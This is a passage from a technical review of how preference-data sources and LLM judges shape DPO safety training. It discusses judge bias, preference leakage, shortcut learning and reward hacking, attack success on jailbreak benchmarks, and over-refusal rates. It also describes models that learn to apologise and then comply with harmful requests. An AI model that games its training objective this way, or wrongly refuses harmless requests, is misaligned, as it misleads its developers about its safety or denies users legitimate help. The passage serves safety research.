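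If the judge had split the pairs evenly, the best value of $d$ would be zero and the tone would not change. If it had preferred responses without apologies, as Command R does, the model would learn to stop apologizing. The responses are the same in all three cases, and none of the pairs contains information about whether to refuse.

More apologies are harmless in themselves, although Kim and Kim's results suggest that a stock opening can increase over-refusal. A greater danger is that the judge also prefers harmful answers when they begin with an apology, as most of Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's judges did. If both responses in a pair comply with a harmful request and only one apologizes first, DPO reinforces apologizing and then complying. The same judge would rate the trained model as safer.

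### Preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied a related problem in evaluation. If the judge is closely related to the generator, it tends to favor the habits that the student model has picked up from the generator, and gives the student a higher score than an unrelated judge would. The researchers distinguish three kinds of relatedness:

- The generator and the judge are the same model.
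- One inherits from the other, through fine-tuning or through training on its outputs.
- Both belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers, using versions with no earlier instruction training. The three generators then judged the fine-tuned models in pairs on two general benchmarks.

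The preference leakage score measures how much more each judge favors its own student than the other judge does. If $WR(i,j)$ is the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, and $A(i,j)$ is the average of $WR(i,i)$ and $WR(i,j)$, then

$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{WR(i,i)-A(i,j)}{A(i,j)} + \frac{WR(j,j)-A(j,i)}{A(j,i)}\right)$$

For example, suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student only 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. Gemini's figure for its own student is also 20% above the average of the two judges, so the score is 20%.

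Between GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. Between Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%. Between GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero for both. Li, Sun and colleagues call the problem widespread, but every high score in this experiment involves Gemini. Leakage seems to depend on how much two judges' preferences differ, as well as on which model trained which student. The score also doesn't compare the judgments with an outside standard of quality, so it cannot show which judge is right.

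The researchers then varied the relationship between generator and judge, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini families:

| Relation of generator to judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's outputs, same prompts reused | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's outputs, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

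In the inheritance tests, a Mistral model trained on the judge's responses wrote the data for a second Mistral model. The judge's preferences were almost unchanged after this extra step. A developer's model could therefore pick up GPT-4o's tendencies even if the developer never used GPT-4o as a generator, because the open model they used instead was trained on GPT-4o's text.

Such links are hard to detect because developers rarely disclose what their models trained on, and judges don't reliably recognize their own students' writing. When Li, Sun and colleagues asked them to, accuracy ranged from 30% to 53%, no better than guessing. But a small classifier trained for this task identified which of three students had written a response 82.4% of the time. The leakage score rose steadily with the share of synthetic data in the training mix, with no threshold below which it disappeared.

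Most of these figures concern judges whose own writing, or text derived from it, was in the training data. In one further test, the judges supplied only labels. The researchers first fine-tuned Mistral on human-written data, then had GPT-4o and Gemini choose between two sampled responses to each prompt, and trained with DPO on each judge's choices. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for supervised fine-tuning on the judges' responses. So labels alone can transfer some of a judge's taste, but much less than its responses do. The paper attributes the reduction to DPO, although the test changed both the training method and the source of the text. The test also covered only one pair of judges on general prompts, so the effect could differ in size on safety data.

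### Reward models with different starting points

Developers build a reward model by further training an ordinary language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied how much of the original model remains in the reward model. They had ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma score single words as answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively high ranks to words about achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

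These reward models differed in their training data too, so the researchers trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed for about the first third of training and then stopped closing. Removing most of the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 pairs, and that still didn't close the gap between either of them and Qwen. The same leanings appear in the word probabilities of the original Llama and Gemma models before any instruction training, which suggests they come from pretraining.

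Two developers with the same human preference data could therefore select different responses for their self-generated safety data because they built their reward models on different base models. Christian and colleagues scored single words, so the effect on refusals is unknown. They found that Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based ones favored words about care. If reward models show similar preferences when scoring full responses, this might affect whether they prefer a refusal that cites a rule or one that expresses concern.

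### Repeated training in a healthcare assistant

A labeller's errors can build up if developers train on its judgments repeatedly. *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment* (Nghiem, Panda et al., 2025) describes five cycles of training on harmful and harmless medical prompts. In each cycle, the target model answered the prompts and a judge classified each answer as accept, caution or refuse. The researchers trained the target on these judgments with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single responses marked good or bad, and then with DPO. The version the judge scored higher went on to the next cycle.

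They compared three judges for two of their targets, Meditron-8B (a medical version of Llama) and Mistral-7B. The judges were the target itself, Llama 3.2 3B, and a copy of Llama 3.2 3B fine-tuned to reproduce GPT-4o-mini's labels. GPT-4o-mini also graded every result independently of the training, after its labels had closely matched the researchers' own on 200 responses. The table shows the best model from each run, as chosen by the judge used in training.

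| Target | Judge in training | Safety score (GPT-4o-mini) | Wrongful refusals (training judge) | Wrongful refusals (GPT-4o-mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-8B | itself | 0.82 | 41% | 53% |
| Meditron-8B | Llama 3B | 0.69 | 26% | 19% |
| Meditron-8B | fine-tuned Llama 3B | 0.71 | 9% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B | itself | 0.62 | 0% | 18% |
| Mistral-7B | Llama 3B | 0.73 | 41% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B | fine-tuned Llama 3B | 0.80 | 12% | 33% |

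The safety score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones. A wrongful refusal is a refusal or a merely cautious answer to a harmless prompt.

Meditron became much too strict when it was trained on its own judgments. On the test set, one cycle of DPO raised its safety score from 0.57 to 0.81, but also raised its wrongful refusals from 17% to 79%. Later cycles reduced wrongful refusals, but GPT-4o-mini still found 53% on the validation set at the end. Mistral was too lenient with itself, and training on its own judgments improved its safety only modestly. As its own judge, it found no wrongful refusals, while GPT-4o-mini found 18%.

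An outside judge helped both models, but no single judge was best. Plain Llama 3B gave Meditron by far the lowest rate of wrongful refusals, with some loss of safety. Fine-tuned Llama 3B made Mistral the safest but nearly doubled its wrongful refusals compared with self-judging. The fine-tuned judge had agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 86% of test responses, yet it put Meditron's rate of wrongful refusals at 9%, while GPT-4o-mini put it at 46%. The test responses came from the models before training, so the judge was probably less reliable on the kinds of answers that training produced.

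The target wrote new responses in every cycle, so these results reflect both the labels and the changing responses. They still show that a single accuracy check at the start is not enough. Nghiem and colleagues suggest combining several judges but did not test this.

### Several judges, written rubrics and unrelated judges

Combining judges helps most when their biases point in different directions. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant built one panel from the larger model in each family, another from the smaller models, and a third from Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They chose the last three partly because Sonnet favors the second response and Llama the first. Superficial changes affected this panel's judgments least, and it agreed with people 70% of the time, about as often as the best single judge. It still favored apologies, because two of its three members did and decisions went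 by majority vote.

Written rubrics replace an overall verdict with specific yes-or-no questions. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that judges favored their own outputs less with rubrics than when choosing between two responses. The bias remained even where a program could check the answer. On coding problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failed code as an unrelated model's, though it made few errors overall. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced but did not remove the bias on an instruction-following test.

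Rubrics may help less with safety. On medical conversations, Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on rubric items that penalize a response for doing something wrong, and many safety rules take that form. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests requests that would shift power from some people to others, instructs its judge to grade content and ignore tone. Two judges still disagreed on 151 of 2,880 responses, and in 133 of those, only the benchmark's main judge labeled the response a refusal. The disagreements cover only 5% of responses, but at least one judge's errors go mostly in one direction, so they would not average out in a dataset. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant proposed asking judges narrower questions, such as whether a response contains misinformation, but did not test this.

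The main evidence for using an unrelated judge is the drop in leakage from 23.6% for the same model to 2.8% for a distant relative. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) requires one judge for training and another for evaluation. A developer who uses one guard model to filter the training data and grade the result loses this protection. An unrelated judge can also check an existing judge's grades. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), GPT-4o had graded harmful responses from GPT-4.1, a model from the same developer, so the researchers had Claude regrade all 125 and found no sign that GPT-4o had been lenient.

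If no unrelated judge is available, developers can try to correct the bias of the one they have. Li, Sun and colleagues tested this on human-labeled pairs in which one response came from a student of GPT-4. Adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate set of examples cut its excess errors in the student's favor from 17.8 to 7.3 percentage points. Step-by-step reasoning lowered them only to 15.6, and a modified prompt did not help. Using an unrelated judge does not correct that judge's other biases, so one that favors apologies will still choose the apologetic refusal, whichever model wrote it.

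## Seven data sources compared on six models

In *More is Less* (2nd Conference on Language Modeling), Wang and colleagues tested whether the source of preference data affects how safe a model becomes. They trained six models on seven versions of a safety dataset, with the same prompts and training settings but different sources of responses and labels. Self-generated data gave the lowest attack success rate on all six models. The highest rates came from always labeling an outside response as chosen and the trained model's own as rejected, even when the outside response was GPT-4o's. Wang and colleagues attribute this to differences in style that let a model satisfy the training objective without learning to be safe. The effect is large, but some of the labels ignored safety, and the experiment can't fully separate this simpler cause from style.

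### The experiment

Each target was a base model with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers first trained it with supervised fine-tuning on 50,000 general examples from UltraFeedback and 50,000 safety examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. They then built seven sets of preference pairs from the same 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts and trained a copy of the target on each set using DPO, with $\beta$ at 0.1 and three passes through the data.

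Three of the sets are direct pairings, in which the preferred response always comes from an outside source and the rejected one from the target model. The outside responses were written by GPT-4o or larger open models, or taken from those that annotators preferred in PKU-SafeRLHF.

In three more sets, a reward model picked the best and worst response to each prompt from the target's own responses, the six-model pool, or the eleven-model pool. The seventh set kept the dataset's original human-labeled pairs, in which small Alpaca models had written both responses.

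For the safety test, the trained models answered the first 100 requests in AdvBench. GPT-4o used Meta's usage policy to score each answer from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful), and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. Wang and colleagues call this a jailbreaking test, but they don't mention adding any wording to the requests to get around safety training.

| Source of the pairs | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B v0.1 | Mistral-7B v0.3 | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mean |
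|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen over self | 51% | 64% | 31% | 56% | 69% | 68% | 57% |
| GPT-4o over self | 53% | 56% | 30% | 52% | 66% | 66% | 54% |
| Larger models over self | 47% | 50% | 33% | 62% | 69% | 68% | 55% |
| Pool of six | 39% | 26% | 3% | 17% | 45% | 40% | 28% |
| Pool of eleven | 25% | 30% | 4% | 5% | 30% | 39% | 22% |
| Human-labeled pairs | 22% | 27% | 4% | 25% | 35% | 41% | 26% |
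| Self-generated | 10% | 16% | 1% | 3% | 27% | 29% | 14% |

The three direct pairings have the three highest rates on every target. The choice of outside source hardly matters, since the outside sources' means are within three points of each other. Preference leakage can't explain the result, because GPT-4o was the judge and leakage would have made the models trained on its responses look safer than they were.

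### General benchmarks

Wang and colleagues describe the problem as specific to safety. They applied the same recipes to 10,000 general prompts from UltraFeedback and tested the resulting models on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. For each target model, the average score varied by no more than two percentage points across all data sources. These averages show no gain from multi-model data, although the paper's abstract says it improves general performance.

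Some scores on individual tests differed more than the averages. Mistral-7B v0.3 scored 37% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, after training on GPT-4o over self, compared with 47% after training on the original UltraFeedback pairs. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, it scored 50% with GPT-4o over self and 39% with UltraFeedback. GPT-4o over self also beat self-generated data on TruthfulQA for all six target models, by 4 to 11 points.

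These are also different models from the ones in the safety test, because they trained on different prompts. The benchmarks therefore can't show whether the models with high attack success rates kept their general abilities. They also show little about how a model writes or when it refuses.

Some evidence suggests that the source of the data matters outside safety too. *CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual training, used DPO to train EuroLLM-9B on pairs written by the smaller aya-3B. The gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero, whereas EuroLLM-9B's own pairs had improved it in 10 of 14 settings. *CroCo* attributes the difference to which model wrote the data, not to the data's quality, although a generator a third of the target's size could easily write pairs that are both a worse match for the target and lower in quality.

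### The shortcut explanation

Wang and colleagues think direct pairing leads to reward hacking, where a model does well on its training objective without learning what the developers intended. Their first piece of evidence is the training loss, which dropped almost to zero within the first few steps with GPT-4o over self and stayed there. With self-generated pairs, the loss started high and fell slowly. They conclude that the model trained on GPT-4o over self learned to recognize superficial differences between GPT-4o's writing and the target model's.

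Small changes in style are enough to bring the loss this low. A loss of 0.01 requires a difference of about 4.6 between the two implicit rewards. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities has to shift by 46, or about 0.15 per token if each response has 150 tokens. The target could achieve this by making each chosen token about 17% more probable and each rejected token about 14% less probable, without changing how often it refuses.

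Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, explain why such data trains so quickly. They studied a simplified case in which only the model's last layer, $W$, changes during DPO, and proved that with high probability

$$\lVert W(t)-W(0)\rVert \le 6\beta'\eta t\, d^{\,\Delta-\frac{1}{2}}$$

The left side is how far the layer has moved after $t$ steps. On the right, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\beta'$ is a rescaled version of $\beta$, and $d$ is the number of dimensions in the model's internal representation of a text. The average preferred and non-preferred examples are $d^{\Delta}$ apart, so a wider gap raises the limit on how fast the layer can change.

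Im and Li also trained Llama-2-7B to agree or disagree with statements expressing opinions and personality traits. The loss fell fastest for the traits whose positive and negative statements were furthest apart. When the model learned two traits at once, it learned the more distinguishable one faster. If GPT-4o's responses differ from the target's more clearly in style than in safety, DPO should likewise pick up the style first.

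But pairs with a very clear difference in safety would produce the same curve, so a loss that falls quickly does not prove there is a shortcut.

Wang and colleagues also use a linear classifier to measure the gap between the chosen and rejected responses in each pair. When GPT-4o's responses were chosen over the model's own, the classifier scored nearly all chosen responses close to 1 and nearly all rejected ones close to 0. On self-generated pairs, the scores overlapped much more. Across all the trained models, those with the lowest attack success rates had trained on moderately separable data, as measured by the classifier's loss. The researchers suggest that very separable pairs encourage the model to learn shortcuts, while pairs that are hard to separate may contain little safety signal or contradictory labels.

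High separability can also come from good labels. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compared the internal representations of chosen and rejected responses in ordinary preference datasets. The two groups mostly overlapped, but their averages clearly differed across several model families. The difference was smaller for HH-RLHF, which has noisier annotations, and disappeared when the researchers shuffled the labels. A dataset in which every chosen response refused and every rejected one complied would also be easy to separate, and it would teach refusal well.

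### Controls for length, format and relevance

If the shortcut relied on a few obvious features, removing them should make the model safer. Wang and colleagues tried this on the human-chosen over self pairs. The attack success rate before the removal was 51%, which matches the result for Llama-2-7B.

The target's responses to the safety prompts were longer on average than the human-chosen ones, so length could reveal the label. Equalizing the average lengths changed the rate to 49%. The target's responses also contained stray formatting, including speaker labels and markers for missing input. With these removed, the rate was 60%. Finally, the researchers kept only pairs in which GPT-4 rated both responses as addressing the prompt equally closely, and the rate was 53%.

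None of the controls helped noticeably, but the test could only have detected a large effect. With 100 prompts and rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two models is about 14 points. A control that lowered the true rate by 10 points could easily have appeared to do nothing, and the 9-point rise after cleaning the format could be chance.

The controls also leave most of a model's style in place. Individual pairs can still differ in length when the averages are equal, and Sun and colleagues could identify a model from its shuffled words after removing all punctuation and formatting. Wang and colleagues conclude that more complex hidden factors must be responsible. The problem may instead lie in the labels, which none of the three controls corrected.

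### Labels assigned without judging safety

A direct pairing trains the target to comply whenever the outside response complies and the target's own response refuses. How often this happens depends on how often each model refuses.

Suppose GPT-4o refuses 70% of the prompts and the target independently refuses 50%. In 35% of pairs the chosen response refuses and the rejected one complies, and in 15% the reverse is true, so on balance training on the data makes the target refuse more. But if supervised fine-tuning has already taught the target to refuse 85% of the prompts, only 10.5% of pairs favor refusal and 25.5% favor compliance, so the same GPT-4o responses make the target less safe. These numbers are invented, since Wang and colleagues don't report how often either model refused the training prompts.

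The human-chosen responses are an even weaker guide to safety. Ji and colleagues collected separate helpfulness, harmlessness and combined preferences for PKU-SafeRLHF, and Wang and colleagues don't say which they used. Even the harmlessness label only means that a response was the safer of two, and both may be harmful. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) had GPT-4o-mini check about 43,000 pairs from the dataset and found that 82.2% of the chosen responses were unsafe. Training the target model to prefer such a response to its own, which might be a refusal, would often teach it the opposite of what was intended.

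The choice of rejected responses had a large effect on safety. The human-labeled pairs and the human-chosen over self pairs have the same chosen responses, but replacing the original rejected responses with the target's own raised the mean attack success rate from 26% to 57%. On general tasks, by contrast, Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen responses matters more than the quality of the rejected ones.

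This comparison fits both explanations. In the original pairs, similar Alpaca models had written both responses, and annotators had compared them. The replacement removed the annotators' judgments and also widened the difference in style. A better test would keep GPT-4o's and the target's responses but have a reward model choose between them. Wang and colleagues describe this variant, and a similar one for the larger models, but their full table of safety results doesn't include either.

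Kumar and colleagues' main experiment shows what happens when the labels are more reliable. They combined PKU-SafeRLHF with HH-RLHF and kept only pairs in which GPT-4o-mini judged the chosen response safe and the rejected one unsafe. This left roughly 11,000 of about 93,000 pairs. They then ran standard DPO on three models whose built-in refusals had been removed, and measured harmful responses on AdvBench:

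| Target | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 93.8% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.4% | 45.9% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 73.1% | 2.1% |

None of these target models wrote any of the training responses, so DPO can teach a model safety using responses from other models, although the mismatch may make training less effective. The experiment provides less evidence about a mismatch between the models that wrote the two responses in a pair, because both responses came from the same dataset and therefore from similar models.

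### Self-generated data against the pools

The fairest comparison in *More is Less* is between self-generated data and the two pools, since a reward model ranked the responses in all three. Self-generated data still does best, with a mean attack success rate of 14%, compared with 22% for the pool of eleven and 28% for the pool of six. This lead is much smaller than its lead over the direct pairings, which is about 40 points.

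With only 100 prompts, chance accounts for a good part of these gaps. If a model's true rate is $p$, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{100}}$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, attack success is 16% with self-generated data and 30% with the pool of eleven, with standard errors of 3.7 and 4.6 points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 5.9 points, so the 95% interval for the 14-point gap runs from about 2 to 26 points. The table gives the same calculation for each target, along with a second measure of attack success that counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase.

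| Target | Pool of eleven, GPT-4o score | Self-generated, GPT-4o score | Gap in points, with 95% margin | Pool of eleven, keyword score | Self-generated, keyword score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 25% | 10% | 15 ± 10 | 42% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 16% | 14 ± 12 | 43% | 43% |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 4% | 1% | 3 ± 4 | 14% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 5% | 3% | 2 ± 5 | 12% | 68% |
| Qwen2-7B | 30% | 27% | 3 ± 13 | 51% | 61% |
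| Qwen2.5-7B | 39% | 29% | 10 ± 13 | 56% | 59% |

The gap is clearly larger than the sampling error only for the two Llama models. Both versions of each target answered the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt might narrow the margins of error, but the paper gives only totals. Self-generated data did better on all six targets. If the two sources were equally good and the six results independent, one source or the other would win all six comparisons about 3% of the time. The results aren't fully independent, though, because every target answered the same 100 prompts.

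Those prompts also overlap. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark based on US criminal law, found that many of AdvBench's bomb questions differ by only a word or two. A hundred such prompts provide less information than a hundred unrelated ones, so the real margins of error are somewhat wider.

Results also vary between training runs, and Wang and colleagues report one result for each combination of target and data source. Kumar and colleagues repeated each DPO run three times, changing the order of the examples and the starting values of the trained weights. The standard deviation on AdvBench was 0.2 points for Yi-1.5-9B and 1.0 for Llama-3-8B, but 10.3 for Qwen3-8B. If Wang and colleagues' Qwen models vary as much, two runs on equally good data would often differ by more than 10 points.

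Distance from the target also does not easily explain the results for the two pools. Wang and colleagues argue that safety depends strongly on how closely the training data resembles the target's own output. The pool of eleven adds GPT-4o and four much larger models, so its data should be further from a 7-billion-parameter target's output than data from the pool of six. Yet four of the six targets were safer when trained on data from the pool of eleven, and the mean was lower. Perhaps the added models wrote better refusals for the reward model to select.

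### Disagreement between the scores

The keyword scores reverse the ranking, with the pool of eleven producing safer models than self-generated data on five targets and equally safe ones on the sixth. The two measures differ most on Mistral-7B v0.3, where the model trained on self-generated data has an attack success rate of 3% by GPT-4o's score and 68% by keywords.

GPT-4o's score is probably closer to the truth, since Souly and colleagues found that searching for refusal phrases greatly overstates harmfulness. The two scores may differ partly because of how the models word their refusals. In the paper's examples, the model trained on the pool of eleven refuses to write a hacking script with "Sorry, but I can't complete this task", which a phrase list would recognize. The model trained on self-generated data begins its refusal with "This instruction is not appropriate for this platform",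 which is easier to miss. A model trained on the pool picks up stock refusals from other models, which improves its keyword score whether or not it refuses more often.

GPT-4o's scores have a weakness too, because they can be high for answers that show a willingness to help but would be of little use to an attacker. For the same request, the paper shows three such answers that received a 5, from models trained on the human-labeled pairs and on two of the direct pairings. None contains code, and two mostly list what such a script "should be able to" do. A scorer that required specific instructions would probably rate these answers much lower, so some of the direct pairings' high attack success rates may come from responses that comply but give little useful help.

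### No starting point and no test of over-refusal

Wang and colleagues give no attack success rate for the targets after supervised fine-tuning and before DPO, so it is unclear whether the 56% for Llama-3.1-8B trained on GPT-4o over self means that the data made the model safer or less safe. If the model started at 80%, the data made it safer, though less so than other data would have, whereas if it started at 30%, the data undid much of its earlier safety training. Wang and colleagues write that direct pairing "significantly degrades safety performance", but their results support this only relative to the other data sources.

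The study also doesn't test for over-refusal. Self-generated data might lead partly because models trained on it refuse more requests of every kind, or it might cause less over-refusal than the alternatives.

Later studies disagree on how much over-refusal DPO causes with this kind of data. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained models from eight families on PKU-SafeRLHF. DPO made them much safer, but it also made them refuse more harmless requests and give worse answers in general. Kumar and colleagues found almost no over-refusal on XSTest after training on their filtered pairs. Their models started without any built-in refusals, which may partly explain this.

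### Attempts to repeat the result

Wang and colleagues repeated the safety comparison with 10,000 prompts from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, and self-generated data again produced the safest models. They report these results only in a chart. The repeat makes it less likely that the finding depends on PKU-SafeRLHF's prompts, but it used the same design as the main experiment, so the direct pairings still have no safety judgment.

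No other group seems to have repeated the full comparison. The closest later result is a failure with self-generated data. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) used DPO on a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters, pairing its own refusals with its own harmful answers. By the end of training, the model ranked nearly every pair correctly but refused none of 16 new harmful prompts. Menezes and colleagues point out that DPO compares the probabilities of two complete responses, while the first token largely decides whether a model refuses. Their model was small and had a strong tendency to comply, so the result may not apply to Wang and colleagues' targets, which had already trained on safety examples. The project's next model learned to refuse through supervised fine-tuning instead and handled 97.2% of 218 harmful prompts safely.

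## Fixed pairs of a larger and a smaller model, as in Olmo 3

Developers who use a fixed pair normally label the larger model's response as chosen without using a judge, which makes the data cheap to produce. The Allen Institute for AI built almost half of the preference data for its Olmo 3 chat model this way. DPO on such data teaches the target model whatever distinguishes the larger model from the smaller one. Models trained on this data have sometimes done as well on general benchmarks as models trained on judged data. The training also made Olmo 3 much more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objects, although none of the training examples show that behavior. There is much less evidence about how fixed pairs affect refusals.

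### The delta learning hypothesis

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality, or delta, between two responses, even if it could have written a better response than either. Under this hypothesis, supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses from such pairs doesn't help the model and may harm it, while preference training on the pairs improves the model beyond the level of the chosen responses.

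Their simplest test used the number of bold section headings in a response, which a program can count. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 headings per response.

| Training | Chosen response | Rejected response | Sections written afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3 sections | none | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 2 sections | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 sections | 3 sections | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 3 sections | 6.1 |

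SFT moved the model towards writing three sections, as in the examples it was trained on. In the DPO pairs, the preferred response had three sections and the rejected one had two, and training on this difference made the model add headings until nearly every word was one. A difference of one heading was enough to cause this, even though the number of headings is unrelated to quality.

Geng and colleagues then tried a less artificial difference by training Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own responses to those of Llama 3.2 3B on 50,000 prompts. Its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, whereas SFT on its own responses lowered the average to 62.7 and reversing the preference lowered it to 63.2. These changes are small but in the predicted directions.

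They also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. Each model there is a direction in space, and it is more accurate the closer it points to the correct direction. Preference training moves the student along the difference between the two teachers' directions. At first this improves the student if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, n$$

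Here $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ measure how closely the chosen teacher, the rejected teacher and the student align with the correct direction. The term $n$ is the overlap between the student's errors and the difference between the teachers' errors. In a space with many dimensions, random errors hardly overlap, so $n$ is close to zero and most pairs of teachers with a gap in accuracy help the student. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of possible pairs of teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy help a student with 80% accuracy.

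The result depends on the teachers' errors being drawn at random. Real language models have consistent tendencies, and a difference between two models that appears in every pair does not average out.

### The match with Tülu 3

The preference data for Tülu 3, an openly documented model built on Llama 3.1, follows the pool method. For 271,000 prompts, its developers collected responses from many models, including some with 70 billion parameters or more. GPT-4o scored the responses to each prompt, and the highest-scoring one became the chosen response and a lower-scoring one the rejected response. Geng and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4o's labels at about $10,000.

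They kept Tülu 3's prompts and its 8-billion-parameter target, an SFT checkpoint, and replaced everything else. In their best dataset, Qwen 2.5 3B, which is about as capable as the target, wrote the chosen responses, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote the rejected ones. Training on this dataset raised the target's average on 11 general benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the model trained on Tülu 3's own preference data.

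Model size was a reasonable substitute for a judge. GPT-4o preferred the 3B model's response in 80.5% of the pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels for the same responses gave an average of 62.9.

Geng and colleagues also trained the target on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 sizes. GPT-4o had scored each model's responses from 1 to 5. Benchmark results improved as the gap between the two models' scores grew to about 0.55, and then leveled off. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model made the target worse than it was before training. Geng and colleagues suggest that both responses in those pairs were far better than the target's own, so lowering the probability of the rejected one suppressed good behavior.

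All these results concern general ability, where the larger model in a family is nearly always better. Deniz and colleagues' results for Gemma 3 showed that the larger model is not always better at handling harmful requests.

### What DPO learns from a fixed pair

Let $p_C(y)$ be the probability that the chosen generator writes response $y$ to a given prompt, and $p_R(y)$ the probability that the rejected generator does. Since the generators write independently, for any two responses $a$ and $b$, the pair with $a$ chosen and $b$ rejected occurs with probability $p_C(a)\,p_R(b)$, and the opposite pair with probability $p_C(b)\,p_R(a)$.

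DPO treats $\sigma(R(a)-R(b))$ as the probability that $a$ is the chosen one. The loss on these pairs is smallest when that probability equals the actual share of pairs in which $a$ is chosen:

$$\sigma\big(R(a)-R(b)\big)=\frac{p_C(a)\,p_R(b)}{p_C(a)\,p_R(b)+p_C(b)\,p_R(a)}$$

Converting both sides to log-odds gives

$$R(a)-R(b)=\ln\frac{p_C(a)}{p_R(a)}-\ln\frac{p_C(b)}{p_R(b)}$$

The reward $R(y)=\ln\big(p_C(y)/p_R(y)\big)$ satisfies this for every two responses at once, so it is the best-fitting reward. DPO's implicit reward is also $\beta\ln\big(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$, up to a constant for each prompt. Setting the two equal and solving for the target gives the ideal trained model:

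$$\pi^*(y)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This is Pan and colleagues' formula from earlier, with one model behind each of the two distributions.

An invented example shows what this can do to refusals. Suppose a harmful prompt has only two possible responses, a refusal and an answer. The chosen generator refuses 70% of the time, the rejected generator 75% and the target, before training, 50%. The pairs then divide as follows:

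| Chosen response | Rejected response | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| refuses | refuses | 52.5% |
| answers | answers | 7.5% |
| refuses | answers | 17.5% |
| answers | refuses | 22.5% |

Only the last two rows affect how often the target refuses, and they favor answering by 22.5 to 17.5, a ratio of 1.29. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the odds of answering in the ideal model are multiplied by that ratio to the tenth power, or about 12.3, so the refusal rate falls from 50% towards about 7.5%.

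Both generators refuse more often than the target did, and most of the chosen responses are refusals. SFT on the chosen responses would have raised the target's refusal rate towards 70%. DPO lowers it because the model that generated the chosen responses refuses slightly less often than the one that generated the rejected responses.

Real training stops well short of this optimum because developers typically make only one or a few passes through the data at a low learning rate. If the target model moved a tenth of the way to the optimum in log-odds, it would still refuse 44% of the time, and if it moved halfway, it would refuse 22% of the time. Real models also write many different refusals and answers, and their refusal rates vary by prompt. The derivation therefore predicts the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

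### Safety after training on fixed pairs

Geng and colleagues report their safety results in an appendix. They tested the models on three benchmarks of unsafe requests and three of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training. A higher score means a safer model.

| Preference data | Unsafe requests | Jailbreaks | Average of all six | Jailbreak score of chosen / rejected generator |
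|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 96.2 | 90.1 | 93.2 | |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 96.1 | 89.2 | 92.6 | 71.1 / 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 96.5 | 82.0 | 89.3 | 80.5 / 74.4 |
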